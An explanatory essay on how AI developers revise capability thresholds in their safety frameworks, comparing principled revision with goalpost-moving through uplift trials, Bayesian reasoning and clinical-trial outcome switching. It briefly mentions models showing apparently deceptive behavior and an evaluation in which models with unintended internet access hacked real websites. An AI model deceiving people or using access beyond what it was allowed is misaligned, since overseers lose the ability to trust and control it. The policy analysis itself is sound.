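# Principled revision and goalpost-moving in AI capability thresholds

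## What a capability threshold is and how it can move

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability in an AI model that triggers added duties for the model's developer. Such abilities could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping an untrained person make a biological weapon or by automating cyberattacks. Developers set out their thresholds in safety frameworks, which also describe the tests they run, the safeguards they apply and how they decide whether to release a model. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three companies have revised their frameworks since first publishing them, and outsiders often struggle to tell whether a revision corrects a mistake or postpones a duty.

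### The if-then commitment

Most thresholds are based on an if-then commitment: if a model can do X, the developer must do Y before going further. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from a US foreign-policy think tank, details one case in which X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and a substantial chance means more than roughly 10 percent.

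Y sets two requirements. The developer may release the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer may store the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't meet both requirements should not deploy the model or even keep it.

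Capability thresholds appeal partly because people who disagree about the future can accept the same commitment. Those who think the ability is imminent expect real safeguards soon, while those who think it will never arrive expect to pay for little beyond testing. This arrangement also makes revision contentious, because the developer has to add the safeguards only when a model gets close to having the ability, which is when it has the most reason to reinterpret its promise.

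OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, says a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing the model. "Counterfactual" refers to uplift, which is how much more a person or team can do with a model than without it. A model that recites a textbook fluently may provide very little uplift.

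### Who has a framework and who can change it

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with safety frameworks in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them set capability thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The earliest framework dates from September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later.

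These documents were voluntary, and the companies that wrote them said from early on that the documents would change. Anthropic still describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a "voluntary framework" and a "living document", and OpenAI uses the second phrase too. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) of Google DeepMind wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company's framework "will continue evolving". All twelve frameworks in METR's survey have a clause about updates. Since January 2026 a California law has required large developers to publish a framework, as Anthropic explained shortly before the law took effect, but each developer still sets its own thresholds. More broadly, *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice.

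Some update clauses specify the direction of change. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, says it may raise its threshold if public evidence shows that more capable models can spread freely without significant catastrophic risk. Microsoft expects that better science may add requirements or remove them. Once a model reaches a threshold, G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, will define a more advanced one with stronger safeguards.

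At several companies, the people who can change the framework also receive the test results. The rows below for Anthropic and OpenAI come from those companies' own frameworks, and the other rows come from policy excerpts that METR collected.

| Developer | Who judges the results | Who changes the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two propose changes; the board approves them, consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
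| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group recommends; company leadership decides | The same route |
| G42 | The Frontier AI Governance Board | The same board proposes changes; the Executive Leadership Committee approves them |
| Magic | Engineers run the tests and report high scores to leadership and the board | The board, with input from outside advisers |

The checks differ in strength. Anthropic's officers need their board's approval to change the policy. At OpenAI, the CEO or someone the CEO designates appoints the advisory group and can act without it, although the board may reverse a decision.

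### Five parts that can move

In its framework, a hypothetical developer commits that if a model gives people without laboratory training a substantial chance of completing a certain dangerous laboratory task, it will not release the model until outside testers have tried and failed to get that help past the model's safeguards. A chance is "substantial" if it is above 10 percent and clearly higher than the same people would have with a search engine. The developer must also presume that a model has crossed the threshold unless the evidence shows otherwise.

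To find out, the developer recruits forty novices and sets them a harmless task of similar difficulty. Twenty get the model and a search engine, and the other twenty get only the search engine. Nine people in the model group (45 percent) finish, compared with three in the other group (15 percent), so the model has crossed the threshold and the developer has to hold it back. Small changes in any of five places would alter that conclusion.

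The most obvious way for a developer to move a threshold is to change its wording. If the developer raises "substantial" from 10 percent to 50, nine out of twenty no longer counts. A less noticeable way is to change the comparison. Suppose the framework now measures uplift against whatever is already on the market. The control group gets last year's chatbots, eight of them finish, and the model's contribution shrinks from six people to one. There's a reasonable argument for this, since a model that adds nothing to what anyone can already download arguably adds little risk. But the bar then rises every time any company releases something, even if nobody edits the framework. OpenAI prevents this by using a 2021 baseline.

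The developer could instead keep the wording and change the test. If participants get two days instead of two weeks, or use a version of the model that refuses half their questions, perhaps only four finish, which is barely better than with the search engine. (OpenAI says that it tests versions with a negligible refusal rate, so that safety training does not mask ability.) Most tests are much cheaper than such a trial. The Carnegie Endowment's primer describes a range of tests, from an idealized and impossible experiment with real weapons, through laboratory work on safe stand-ins, to question sets about biology. Answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through the work, so a low score is decent grounds for a rule-out, a finding that a model has not reached a threshold, while a high score is much weaker evidence that it has. Once a model scores high, the developer loses this cheap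 way to get a rule-out, but can regain it by writing harder questions.

A threshold also depends on the standard of proof, which sets how strong the evidence must be, and which side bears the burden, before the threshold counts as crossed or not crossed. The invented trial is small, so even if the model made no difference, a gap at least as wide as nine against three would turn up by chance about 8 percent of the time, by Fisher's exact test, a common calculation for small samples. If the framework required proof of danger at the conventional 5 percent level, the same results would therefore count as "not crossed". Counting only gaps in the dangerous direction halves the figure to about 4 percent, and the threshold would then count as crossed, so a statistical choice that most readers would think minor decides whether the developer can release its model.

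The burden of proof matters because it will probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous ability completely, according to the Carnegie Endowment primer. A developer that had to prove safety beyond all doubt would never release anything, while one that waits for proof of danger may get it after release. In practice, developers settle this partly by judgment. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but its final determination also reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was becoming harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

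A developer can also accept that a model has crossed the threshold but change what it must do as a result. Suppose the invented framework's rule changes from "do not release until outside testers have failed" to "publish a report on the safeguards". The model is still over the threshold, but the developer can now release it without waiting for outside testers. Existing duties vary a lot in how strict they are. At OpenAI's "Critical" level, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Google DeepMind's 2024 framework let the company choose its safeguards case by case.

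Some duties include an exception that lets a developer weaken them because of something another company did. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change, judges that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival. The primer suggests escape clauses of this general kind because careful developers may otherwise fall behind careless ones, which seems a fair worry.

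Finally, someone has to decide which models the rule covers and what its words mean in a particular case, since no text anticipates every model. The invented developer might classify its model as an update to one that it cleared last spring, and so never run the trial. Or it might notice that six of the nine successful participants had once taken a college biology course, and conclude that they weren't novices. Under OpenAI's framework, smaller or adjusted versions of a model already found to be below the High level ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in ability, and the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases about coverage. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls on interpretation. These interpretations don't change the text, so a reader who compares two versions of the framework won't see them.

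### Why developers revise, and why outsiders distrust it

Thresholds should still be open to change, because the early ones were partly guesses. Anthropic wrote that with its 2023 threshold for autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy and sustain itself, it had been trying to "establish some threshold while we developed a better sense of potential threats". The Carnegie Endowment's primer described the whole field in 2024 as "experimenting and prototyping" and warned that many of the field's tests could look ill-conceived within a year or two.

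Tests also need replacing once they are saturated, meaning that models score so high that the tests no longer separate weaker models from stronger ones. Threat models, the accounts of how an ability could lead to harm, improve too, which sometimes adds duties for developers. For example, Flynn and colleagues announced a new threshold for harmful manipulation in 2025, which a framework frozen a year earlier would have lacked. Frequent revision is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of frameworks, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and July 2026, but Anthropic's changes are unusually easy to count because it keeps old versions online and publishes marked-up comparisons for several of them.

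The distrust arises because the developer does the revising. Meeting the duty takes engineering work and delays the developer's releases, and the Carnegie Endowment primer, though it favors if-then commitments, says that in the long run nobody should expect voluntary ones to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. The developer also sees the scores first. By the time the public reads a new wording, the people who approved it may know how their next model scores under both the old wording and the new. Loose drafting makes this worse, because it is hard to tell whether a threshold has moved if it has no number. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which an advocacy group grades AI companies, complained that even the latest and fullest frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority.

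The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that developers act on the triggers they would have written several years ago. It argues that someone writing in 2020 would have called for a pause once models showed what looked like deceptive behavior, which they since have. The proposal is appealing because a person in 2020 had no product waiting for release. But nobody wrote that commitment in 2020, and anyone who reconstructs it today knows which triggers have been met. Hindsight can bias them toward a threshold that has already been crossed about as easily as commercial interest can bias a developer toward one that hasn't.

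A principled revision is a change to a threshold that is justified by evidence or reasoning about the threat, where the justification would hold whatever the developer's next model scored. Goalpost-moving is a change to a threshold, its test or its consequence that a developer makes because a model is about to trigger a duty. A single change can be both, because a developer may make it for that reason even when evidence or reasoning about the threat also justifies it.

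The developer in the forty-novice example might be unhappy with nine out of twenty, review its trial, and find that the harmless stand-in left out the hardest step of the real task. That flaw would exist whatever the result, but the developer probably wouldn't have looked for it if nobody had finished. Over several years, each such correction might be sound and the corrections could still add up to a drift in one direction, because the developer never scrutinized tests with convenient results as closely. Outsiders can seldom see what prompted a change, so usable criteria have to rest on things they can check, such as when the change was made and how the model would have done under the old wording.

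## What would justify changing a threshold

Six questions cover most of what outsiders can check about a revision. They draw on the philosophy of science, medical research, probability theory and recent studies of safety frameworks, and no single source sets them all out.

1. When did the developer make the change? A developer with a model awaiting release has a motive to loosen a threshold that it wouldn't have had a year earlier.
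2. Would the evidence exist, and would it persuade someone with no stake in the release? A developer can't easily tailor evidence to a model's score if outsiders produced it, or if the developer published it before testing the model.
3. Does the change make the duty harder to trigger, or easier? A run of revisions that all loosen needs more explaining than any one of them, because good reasons should sometimes point the other way.
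4. What would the model's result have been under the old wording? If the model falls below both versions of the threshold, the change has deferred nothing so far. If it crosses the old version and falls below the new one, the revision decided the outcome.
5. Which duties disappeared, and what replaced them? A developer might swap a duty to halt for a duty to write a report, and the framework could grow longer while binding the developer less.
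6. Could a reader learn of the change, and the reason for it, from the developer's own account? Critics can test a stated reason against later events.

The direction of a revision seems to be related to how clearly it is disclosed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks and found 306 changes that altered what an existing commitment required. Three quarters of them weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Where developers had published an account of the revision, they failed to clearly identify 70 percent of the weakenings, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings.

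These figures leave out 173 newly added commitments. If each of those counts as a strengthening, the share of weakenings falls from 75 percent to about 48 percent. Language models did much of the classifying, and no second person independently checked it. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent, since the people who write change logs may prefer to describe what they added.

### Changes that only rescue the rule

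Philosophers of science have a similar problem with theories. When a prediction fails, a scientist can give up the theory or add an assumption that explains the failure away, and sometimes adding the assumption is sensible. Astronomers kept Newton's mechanics for decades although Mercury's orbit didn't fit it. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos thought they were right to, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him. He needed some other way to tell a reasonable repair from an excuse.

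Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, judges a repaired theory by what it predicts. He calls a series of theories progressive if each new version predicts some fact that the previous one did not, and if some of those predictions come true. Otherwise the series is degenerating. He contrasts repairs that add content with a "content-decreasing (linguistic) reinterpretation", in which the scientist removes a contradiction by changing what the words mean. He accused Marxists, his best-known target, of inventing extra hypotheses after the event, for example to explain why the first socialist revolution came in backward Russia when they had predicted it for an advanced industrial country.

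A threshold's equivalent of a theory's content is the set of test results that would oblige the developer to act. In the forty-novice example, excluding people who had taken a biology course removes some results from that set and adds none. Suppose the developer instead finds that most novices fail at one particular step, and rewrites the threshold around that step. A model that scores poorly overall but is very good at that step would now oblige the developer to act, although it would not have done so before.

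One way to check a revision is to look for a result that would trigger a duty under the new wording but not under the old. If there isn't one, the revision only loosens the threshold. It may still be correct, but only evidence that the old threshold was too strict can justify it.

Lakatos also judged a series of theories rather than a single one, which is a good reason to look at the direction of several revisions together. He had no objection to a better theory arriving after an observation that the old one couldn't explain, and noted that this often happens. Here the comparison fails in an important respect, because a threshold, unlike a scientific theory, is partly a promise to other people, and the company that made the promise also runs the tests and writes the replacement.

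In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, says he no longer takes thresholds literally. If a model technically crosses one in a way that seems harmless, he expects the developer to modify the threshold or find another way around it. If a model is plainly dangerous but technically below the threshold, he expects the developer to treat it as having crossed. He would prefer developers to honor a threshold even when they think the crossing shouldn't count, because people rushing toward a release will find rationalizations.

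He doesn't want to freeze the rules, however. If developers could never loosen a threshold, they would never dare to write a strict one. He concludes that the bar for changing a rule should be much higher than it is now, especially when a pending event prompts the change, and that developers should accept some real disadvantages from rules they now think are mistaken. He doesn't say how much higher. One workable reading is that the developer applies the old wording to the pending model and the new wording to its successors. A developer with a sound case for the change would then face only one delay, and no developer could avoid that delay by changing the rule.

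### Evidence for a looser threshold

Much of the evidence that developers might cite for loosening a threshold supports only the conclusion that a model is below it. If a trial finds that a model gives novices little help, the developer has grounds to rule out that the model has reached the threshold, and no need to move it. To justify moving the threshold, the developer needs evidence that it was set in the wrong place, either because the ability matters less to the eventual harm than people thought or because the test overstates the ability.

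Four kinds of evidence could help justify changing a threshold, and they differ a lot in strength. Controlled uplift trials are the strongest, because random assignment removes most other explanations for a difference between people with a model and people without it. Analysis of the bottlenecks that actually stop people from causing harm is second, expert judgement is third, and an uneventful deployment record is the weakest.

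*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of practice in the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone through five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The researchers gave 77 of them the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

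The main measure was how many people finished all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 who had the internet but no models (6.6 percent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The model group did better on partial results. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and the model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

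Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in a statistical analysis they had not planned. They estimated that having an AI model multiplied a person's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval runs from a drop of about a quarter in the success rate to more than a doubling.

A developer could fairly cite this trial as a reason to rely less on question sets. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology problems than novices with only the internet. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so 4.16 and 1.4 aren't directly comparable. Still, the contrast supports the suspicion that models help much more with written problems than with laboratory work. A developer that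 tests only with written problems may therefore be triggering its duties too early, and could reasonably add physical trials.

The trial can't support a claim that models are below a threshold of the usual kind. Four successes out of 77 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 13 percent, by the interval method the researchers used for each group, so the trial can't show whether the rate is above or below 10 percent. It also couldn't reliably detect an effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. They calculated that, at the rates they actually saw, a model that doubled the odds of success would have produced a significant result only about 36 percent of the time. It would have produced a null result the other 64 percent or so, compared with at least 95 percent for a useless model, so the null result alone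 is only about one and a half times more likely if the models did nothing than if they doubled the odds.

The result also covers a limited set of models and users. The models dated from mid-2025, and a developer loosening a threshold in late 2026 would be doing so for much stronger ones. Participants had four hours of training, and 40 percent of those with models never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who were using them, so a more practiced user might get considerably more help. On the other hand, Hong and colleagues spared participants the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would stop some people in real life. They caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

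Newer trials will also be out of date by the time they finish. Anthropic, which supported an extensive laboratory trial, wrote in February 2026 that the results of such trials remain ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time a study ends. Its quick tests were also inconclusive, because its models by then passed most of them.

Analysis of bottlenecks can stay valid longer, because some obstacles have little to do with the model. It also most directly supports new wording, since a threshold ought to describe the step that stops people. Researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn the technique from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Assembling DNA and producing the virus proved much harder than expected. Participants struggled to get help with the DNA task because the models often gave them wrong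 sequences and reagents, and a better model might not make these mistakes. The trial therefore shows where uplift could appear later, even though it found little in 2025. A developer that cited only the headline result would miss this, while one that wanted to delay a duty could always name another bottleneck its model had not removed.

Expert judgement ranks third partly because the forecasts for this trial were too high. Before the results, a panel of specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the model group would finish. The actual figures were about half the first prediction and a fifth of the second. The experts overestimated the danger here, which gives some support for loosening thresholds that rest on their intuitions. But experts who misjudge which tasks are hard could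 also underestimate the danger, and developers usually choose the experts they consult.

An uneventful record is weak evidence because catastrophes would be rare even if the threshold were too loose. Suppose a model that has crossed the threshold has a 2 percent chance of leading to an attack each year, and a safe model has none. A year without an attack is then only 1.02 times as likely if the model is safe, and ten such years in a row are only about 1.2 times as likely. The record may also be incomplete. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic ran an evaluation in which its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that the company noticed only when events at OpenAI led it to review old records. If the deployed model had safeguards, its record is also weak evidence of what would happen without them.

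### What suspicious timing is worth

Hong and colleagues loosened a threshold after their study had ended. They had originally counted the virus task as a success if a participant produced 100 billion copies of the viral genome per milliliter. They cut this to 20 billion because participants had received only small volumes of the necessary DNA, and they matched the new figure to what their own staff could achieve. The researchers made the change before they knew which participants had used models, so they couldn't know which group it would favor. They also disclosed it, which distinguishes it from outcome switching, where researchers, without disclosing the switch, report a trial on a different outcome from the one specified.

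*When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, a guide for researchers who depart from a preregistered plan, says that such departures can weaken or strengthen a test and can make the conclusions more valid. An AI developer that has already seen its model's scores could choose a new threshold to suit them, so outsiders have to decide how much weight to give to when the change was made.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, can help assess whether a threshold revision is principled, meaning that the developer would have made the same change with no model at stake. An assessor starts with the odds that the revision is principled, then multiplies them by how many times more likely the evidence is if the revision is principled than if it is merely convenient.

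Suppose an outsider starts with even odds that a revision is principled rather than convenient, then learns that it came just before a release. If such timing is three times as likely for convenient revisions, the odds that the revision is principled fall to 1 to 3, or 25 percent. The outsider then learns that independent researchers had published evidence for the change. If that is 3.5 times as likely for principled revisions, the odds rise to 3.5 to 3, or about 54 percent, which is close to the starting 50 percent.

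Whether a factor of three is plausible depends on how often the developer releases models. If it releases one every seven weeks, a randomly chosen date has a two-in-seven chance, or about 29 percent, of falling in the fortnight before a release. Even if every convenient revision came in that fortnight, the timing would be only 3.5 times likelier for convenient revisions than for randomly timed ones. A factor of three assumes that about 86 percent of convenient revisions come in that fortnight. If only half do, the factor is 1.75. The timing then lowers the probability that the revision is principled to about 36 percent, and the published evidence raises it to 67 percent.

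| Weeks between releases | Chance that a random date falls in the two weeks before a release | Largest factor that timing can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 29% | 3.5 |
| 14 | 14% | 7 |
| 28 | 7% | 14 |

So the timing of a revision provides less evidence when a company releases models more often. But most releases are nowhere near a given threshold. If only every fourth release comes close to triggering the duty, the relevant interval is 28 weeks, and a revision in the two weeks before one of those releases is much more suspicious. Outsiders often can't tell which releases those are unless the developer reports the result under the old wording.

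Honest revisions are also more likely just before a release, because that is when developers test their models and are likely to discover that a threshold is ambiguous or a test is broken. This moves the factor for the date back toward one. The 3.5 figure for the published evidence is just as fragile. If a developer can search a large literature and cite whichever study helps, it will find support about as often for a convenient change as for a principled one. The factor then falls to about one, and the outsider who was at 25 percent after seeing the date stays there.

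### Whether loosening needs stronger evidence

It seems natural to demand more evidence for loosening a threshold than for tightening one. The usual argument is that the two possible mistakes have different consequences. If the developer loosens a threshold that was correct, people may suffer serious harm. If it keeps a threshold that was too strict, the result is delay, wasted engineering and users who can't get legitimate help.

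If a threshold that is too loose causes a loss of H and one that is too strict causes a loss of D, a developer that wants to minimize expected loss should loosen its threshold only if the probability that it is too strict exceeds H/(H + D). If H is nine times D, the developer should loosen the threshold only if it is more than 90 percent sure that the threshold is too strict, but should tighten it once the probability that it is too loose exceeds 10 percent. If the two losses were equal, both figures would be 50 percent, so the asymmetry comes from the difference between the losses and should vary with it.

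(This probability is different from the one in the timing example. That one concerned the developer's reasons, and a developer can have poor reasons for a change that turns out to be correct.)

For catastrophic biology, the harms are plausibly lopsided, most of all when a developer releases a model's weights, because it can't take them back. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can restore a safeguard within days, which lowers H. In cybersecurity, D can be larger than it first appears, because restricting attackers may also deprive defenders of a useful tool. Mowshowitz's point about strict rules also implies a larger D, since a company hurt by one mistaken threshold may write vaguer ones afterward.

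A critic could reply that the old wording doesn't deserve this much protection, since it seems odd to require 90 percent confidence before replacing a number that may have been a guess. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the companies' thresholds as ad hoc, with limited justification. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded twelve companies and found similar problems. Eight scored 10 percent or less for setting measurable thresholds, and none documented how it had decided what level of risk to accept.

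The critic is partly right. Developers can reasonably revise an arbitrary threshold on less evidence, although a guess is as likely to be too loose as too strict, so guessing doesn't reduce the harm of a mistake or the confidence the developer needs. Suppose a threshold was based on careful research and has only a 20 percent chance of being too strict. To raise that to 90 percent, the developer needs evidence that is 36 times likelier if the threshold is too strict than if it isn't. If the threshold was a guess with a 50 percent chance of being too strict, the evidence needs to be only nine times likelier. That is still several times what a null result like that of Hong and colleagues would provide.

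Another reason for the asymmetry is that developers scrutinize inconvenient results more closely, and this would apply even if errors in either direction did equal harm. Suppose a company that wants to release a model commissions five independent analyses, each with a 5 percent chance of wrongly favoring a looser threshold. There is about a 23 percent chance that at least one will wrongly favor it, and the company may publish only that analysis. Outsiders should therefore discount evidence that favors the developer unless they know how many analyses it commissioned and what the others found.

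This second argument concerns the developer's interests, but tightening a threshold can serve those interests too. A company loses little by announcing a strict threshold that no model will approach for years, and it may gain a reputation for caution. Many revisions also tighten some commitments and loosen others, for example by adding a new threshold in one area while weakening a duty in another. The developer should still have to meet the higher standard of justification for the duty it weakened.

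## How clinical trials handle changes to their own rules

Medical researchers have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. A drug company running a clinical trial states in advance what would count as success, and may regret its choice once results begin to arrive. Several teams have compared what researchers promised to measure with what they later published, so there is good evidence about how often researchers change their rules and how often they admit it.

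### How a trial fixes its rules in advance

In a randomized trial, researchers assign patients by chance to either a treatment or a comparison, often a placebo. They first write a protocol, which sets out whom they will enroll, what they will measure and how they will analyze the results. In it they name a primary outcome (also called a primary endpoint), the measurement they will use to judge whether the treatment worked. In a heart trial, this might be the number of deaths within five years. Researchers usually record many secondary outcomes too, but if the treatment fails on the primary outcome, they aren't supposed to count the trial as a success because of a good result on a secondary one.

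The researchers then register the trial by posting its primary outcome and other details in a public, time-stamped database such as ClinicalTrials.gov. Leading medical journals have required this since 2005. During the trial, blinding keeps patients and staff from knowing who is getting the real drug. Long trials often have a data monitoring committee of outside experts who look at the interim results and can recommend stopping if the drug is hurting people. Those running the trial stay blinded. To change the plan partway through, researchers submit a dated revision, called a protocol amendment, to the ethics committee that approved the trial.

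### Why switching outcomes misleads

At the usual 5 percent significance level, a useless drug tested on one outcome has a 5 percent chance of producing a statistically significant result. With k independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 23 percent for five outcomes and 40 percent for ten. Running extra analyses likewise raises the chance that a company that wants to loosen a threshold will get a false positive.

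Half of these flukes would make the drug look harmful, but a company with ten outcomes to choose from would still have about a 22 percent chance of finding one that flatters a useless drug. (Real outcomes tend to move together, since a patient who sleeps better often feels better too, and this brings the figures down.)

Measuring ten outcomes does no harm if readers know there were ten and which one the researchers chose beforehand. Outcome switching hides this information, so readers assume the usual risk of a false positive when the real risk was several times higher.

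A vague protocol lets researchers choose a favorable outcome measure without formally changing the protocol. Evans (2007), in *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed after Initiation*, imagines a 24-week drug study whose stated outcome is "CD4 count", a measure of immune cells. This could mean the count at week 24, the change since the start, whether the count doubled, or whether it rose by at least 50 cells. Researchers who try all four can report the best one and truthfully say that CD4 count was always their outcome. A capability threshold that depends on "meaningful" or "substantial" help gives a developer similar freedom to choose a favorable interpretation.

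### How often researchers switch

Before trials were registered, outsiders could rarely check whether researchers had changed their outcomes, because protocols were usually private. In *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004) compared protocols that ethics committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved in 1994 and 1995 with the published articles. Of 102 published trials, 82 named a primary outcome in the protocol or the article. In 51 of those 82 (62 percent), the researchers had changed, added or dropped a primary outcome, and none of the articles said so. The team also asked the researchers whether they had left any outcomes unreported. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said no, although all 42 had unreported outcomes.

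The switches didn't all favor exciting results, however. Sixteen trials switched toward statistically significant outcomes and 14 toward nonsignificant ones, while the other 21 were mixed or unclear. An undisclosed change is therefore weaker evidence of a motive than it looks, since many researchers seem to have made one without gaining anything obvious. (Some of the 14 may have had a motive after all. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers studying side effects may hope for a nonsignificant result.)

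Registration let anyone check whether researchers had switched outcomes, but the switching continued. Among 323 trials in cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology that appeared in leading journals in 2008, researchers had registered only 147 with a clear primary outcome before the trial ended. In 46 of those 147 (31 percent), the published outcomes differed from the registered ones. Outsiders could tell which results the change favored in only 23 of the 46, and in 19 of those it favored a statistically significant result. That is a much larger share than in the Danish trials, but it excludes the half of cases where outsiders couldn't tell.

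If switching outcomes produces false successes, making it harder to switch should reduce the number of successes. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two (8 percent) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing them, but none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so if researchers had been free to choose the outcome, they could have claimed success in about half of these trials, which is close to the earlier rate.

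Registration may not explain the whole drop. The later trials were all registered and the earlier ones were not, so anything else that changed in heart research around 2000 could have contributed. Kaplan and Irvin checked some other explanations and found, for example, that the later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones. But researchers may already have found the most effective treatments. Eighteen of the 25 later trials also received their first funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so we can't tell from registration what those researchers had planned at the start.

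In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested whether journals would correct the record when someone pointed out that a trial had switched its outcomes. They checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, the main guideline for reporting trials, which allows researchers to change outcomes if they declare and explain the changes. The team therefore counted every declared change as correct reporting. Even so, 58 of the 67 trials had undeclared discrepancies, with an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per article.

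The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* together received 31 and rejected them all.

In reply, editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* wrote that prespecification is "not an altar at which to worship", and that planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be wrong. They were right that this happens, but CONSORT already allows for it, and articles in *Annals* declared only 6 percent of the outcomes they added. The *New England Journal* said it lacked space to report every planned outcome, although its articles added an average of 2.9 undeclared new ones. It also said that interested readers could compare an article with the trial's protocol and registration, but Goldacre and colleagues had found that this took one to seven hours per trial.

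### Study 329

The best-known example of a switch is a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil. In the mid-1990s SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, gave 275 depressed adolescents paroxetine, a placebo, or an older antidepressant called imipramine for eight weeks. The protocol's two primary outcomes were the average fall in a standard depression score and the share of patients whose score fell by at least half or ended at 8 or below. The 2001 article on the trial called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective", as Doshi (2015) noted in *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment*.

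Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, reanalyzed the company's data according to the original protocol. Depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. The 1.6-point difference was smaller than the 4 points defined in the protocol as clinically meaningful, and chance could easily explain it. Paroxetine did no better than placebo on any other planned outcome, and the patients who took it had more suicidal thoughts and behavior.

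The 2001 article reported eight outcomes. Four were not in the protocol, and only those four had significant results. If significance were unrelated to being in the protocol, this exact split would have a 1 in 70 chance of occurring. According to the company's internal report, the four came from an analysis plan that its staff had written about two months before breaking the blind. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for evidence of this plan, which would be a respectable defense, but never got any. They disclosed that two members of their team had served as experts in lawsuits about the drug. This is a reason for some caution, although they followed the company's protocol and published their data so that others could check the work.

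Correction has been slow. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting Paxil for adolescents, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026). The journal first attached a warning to the article in 2025, shortly after a lawyer sued the journal's owner and publisher to force a retraction. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026, when the journal was still reviewing the article 25 years after publishing it.

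### When researchers may change an outcome

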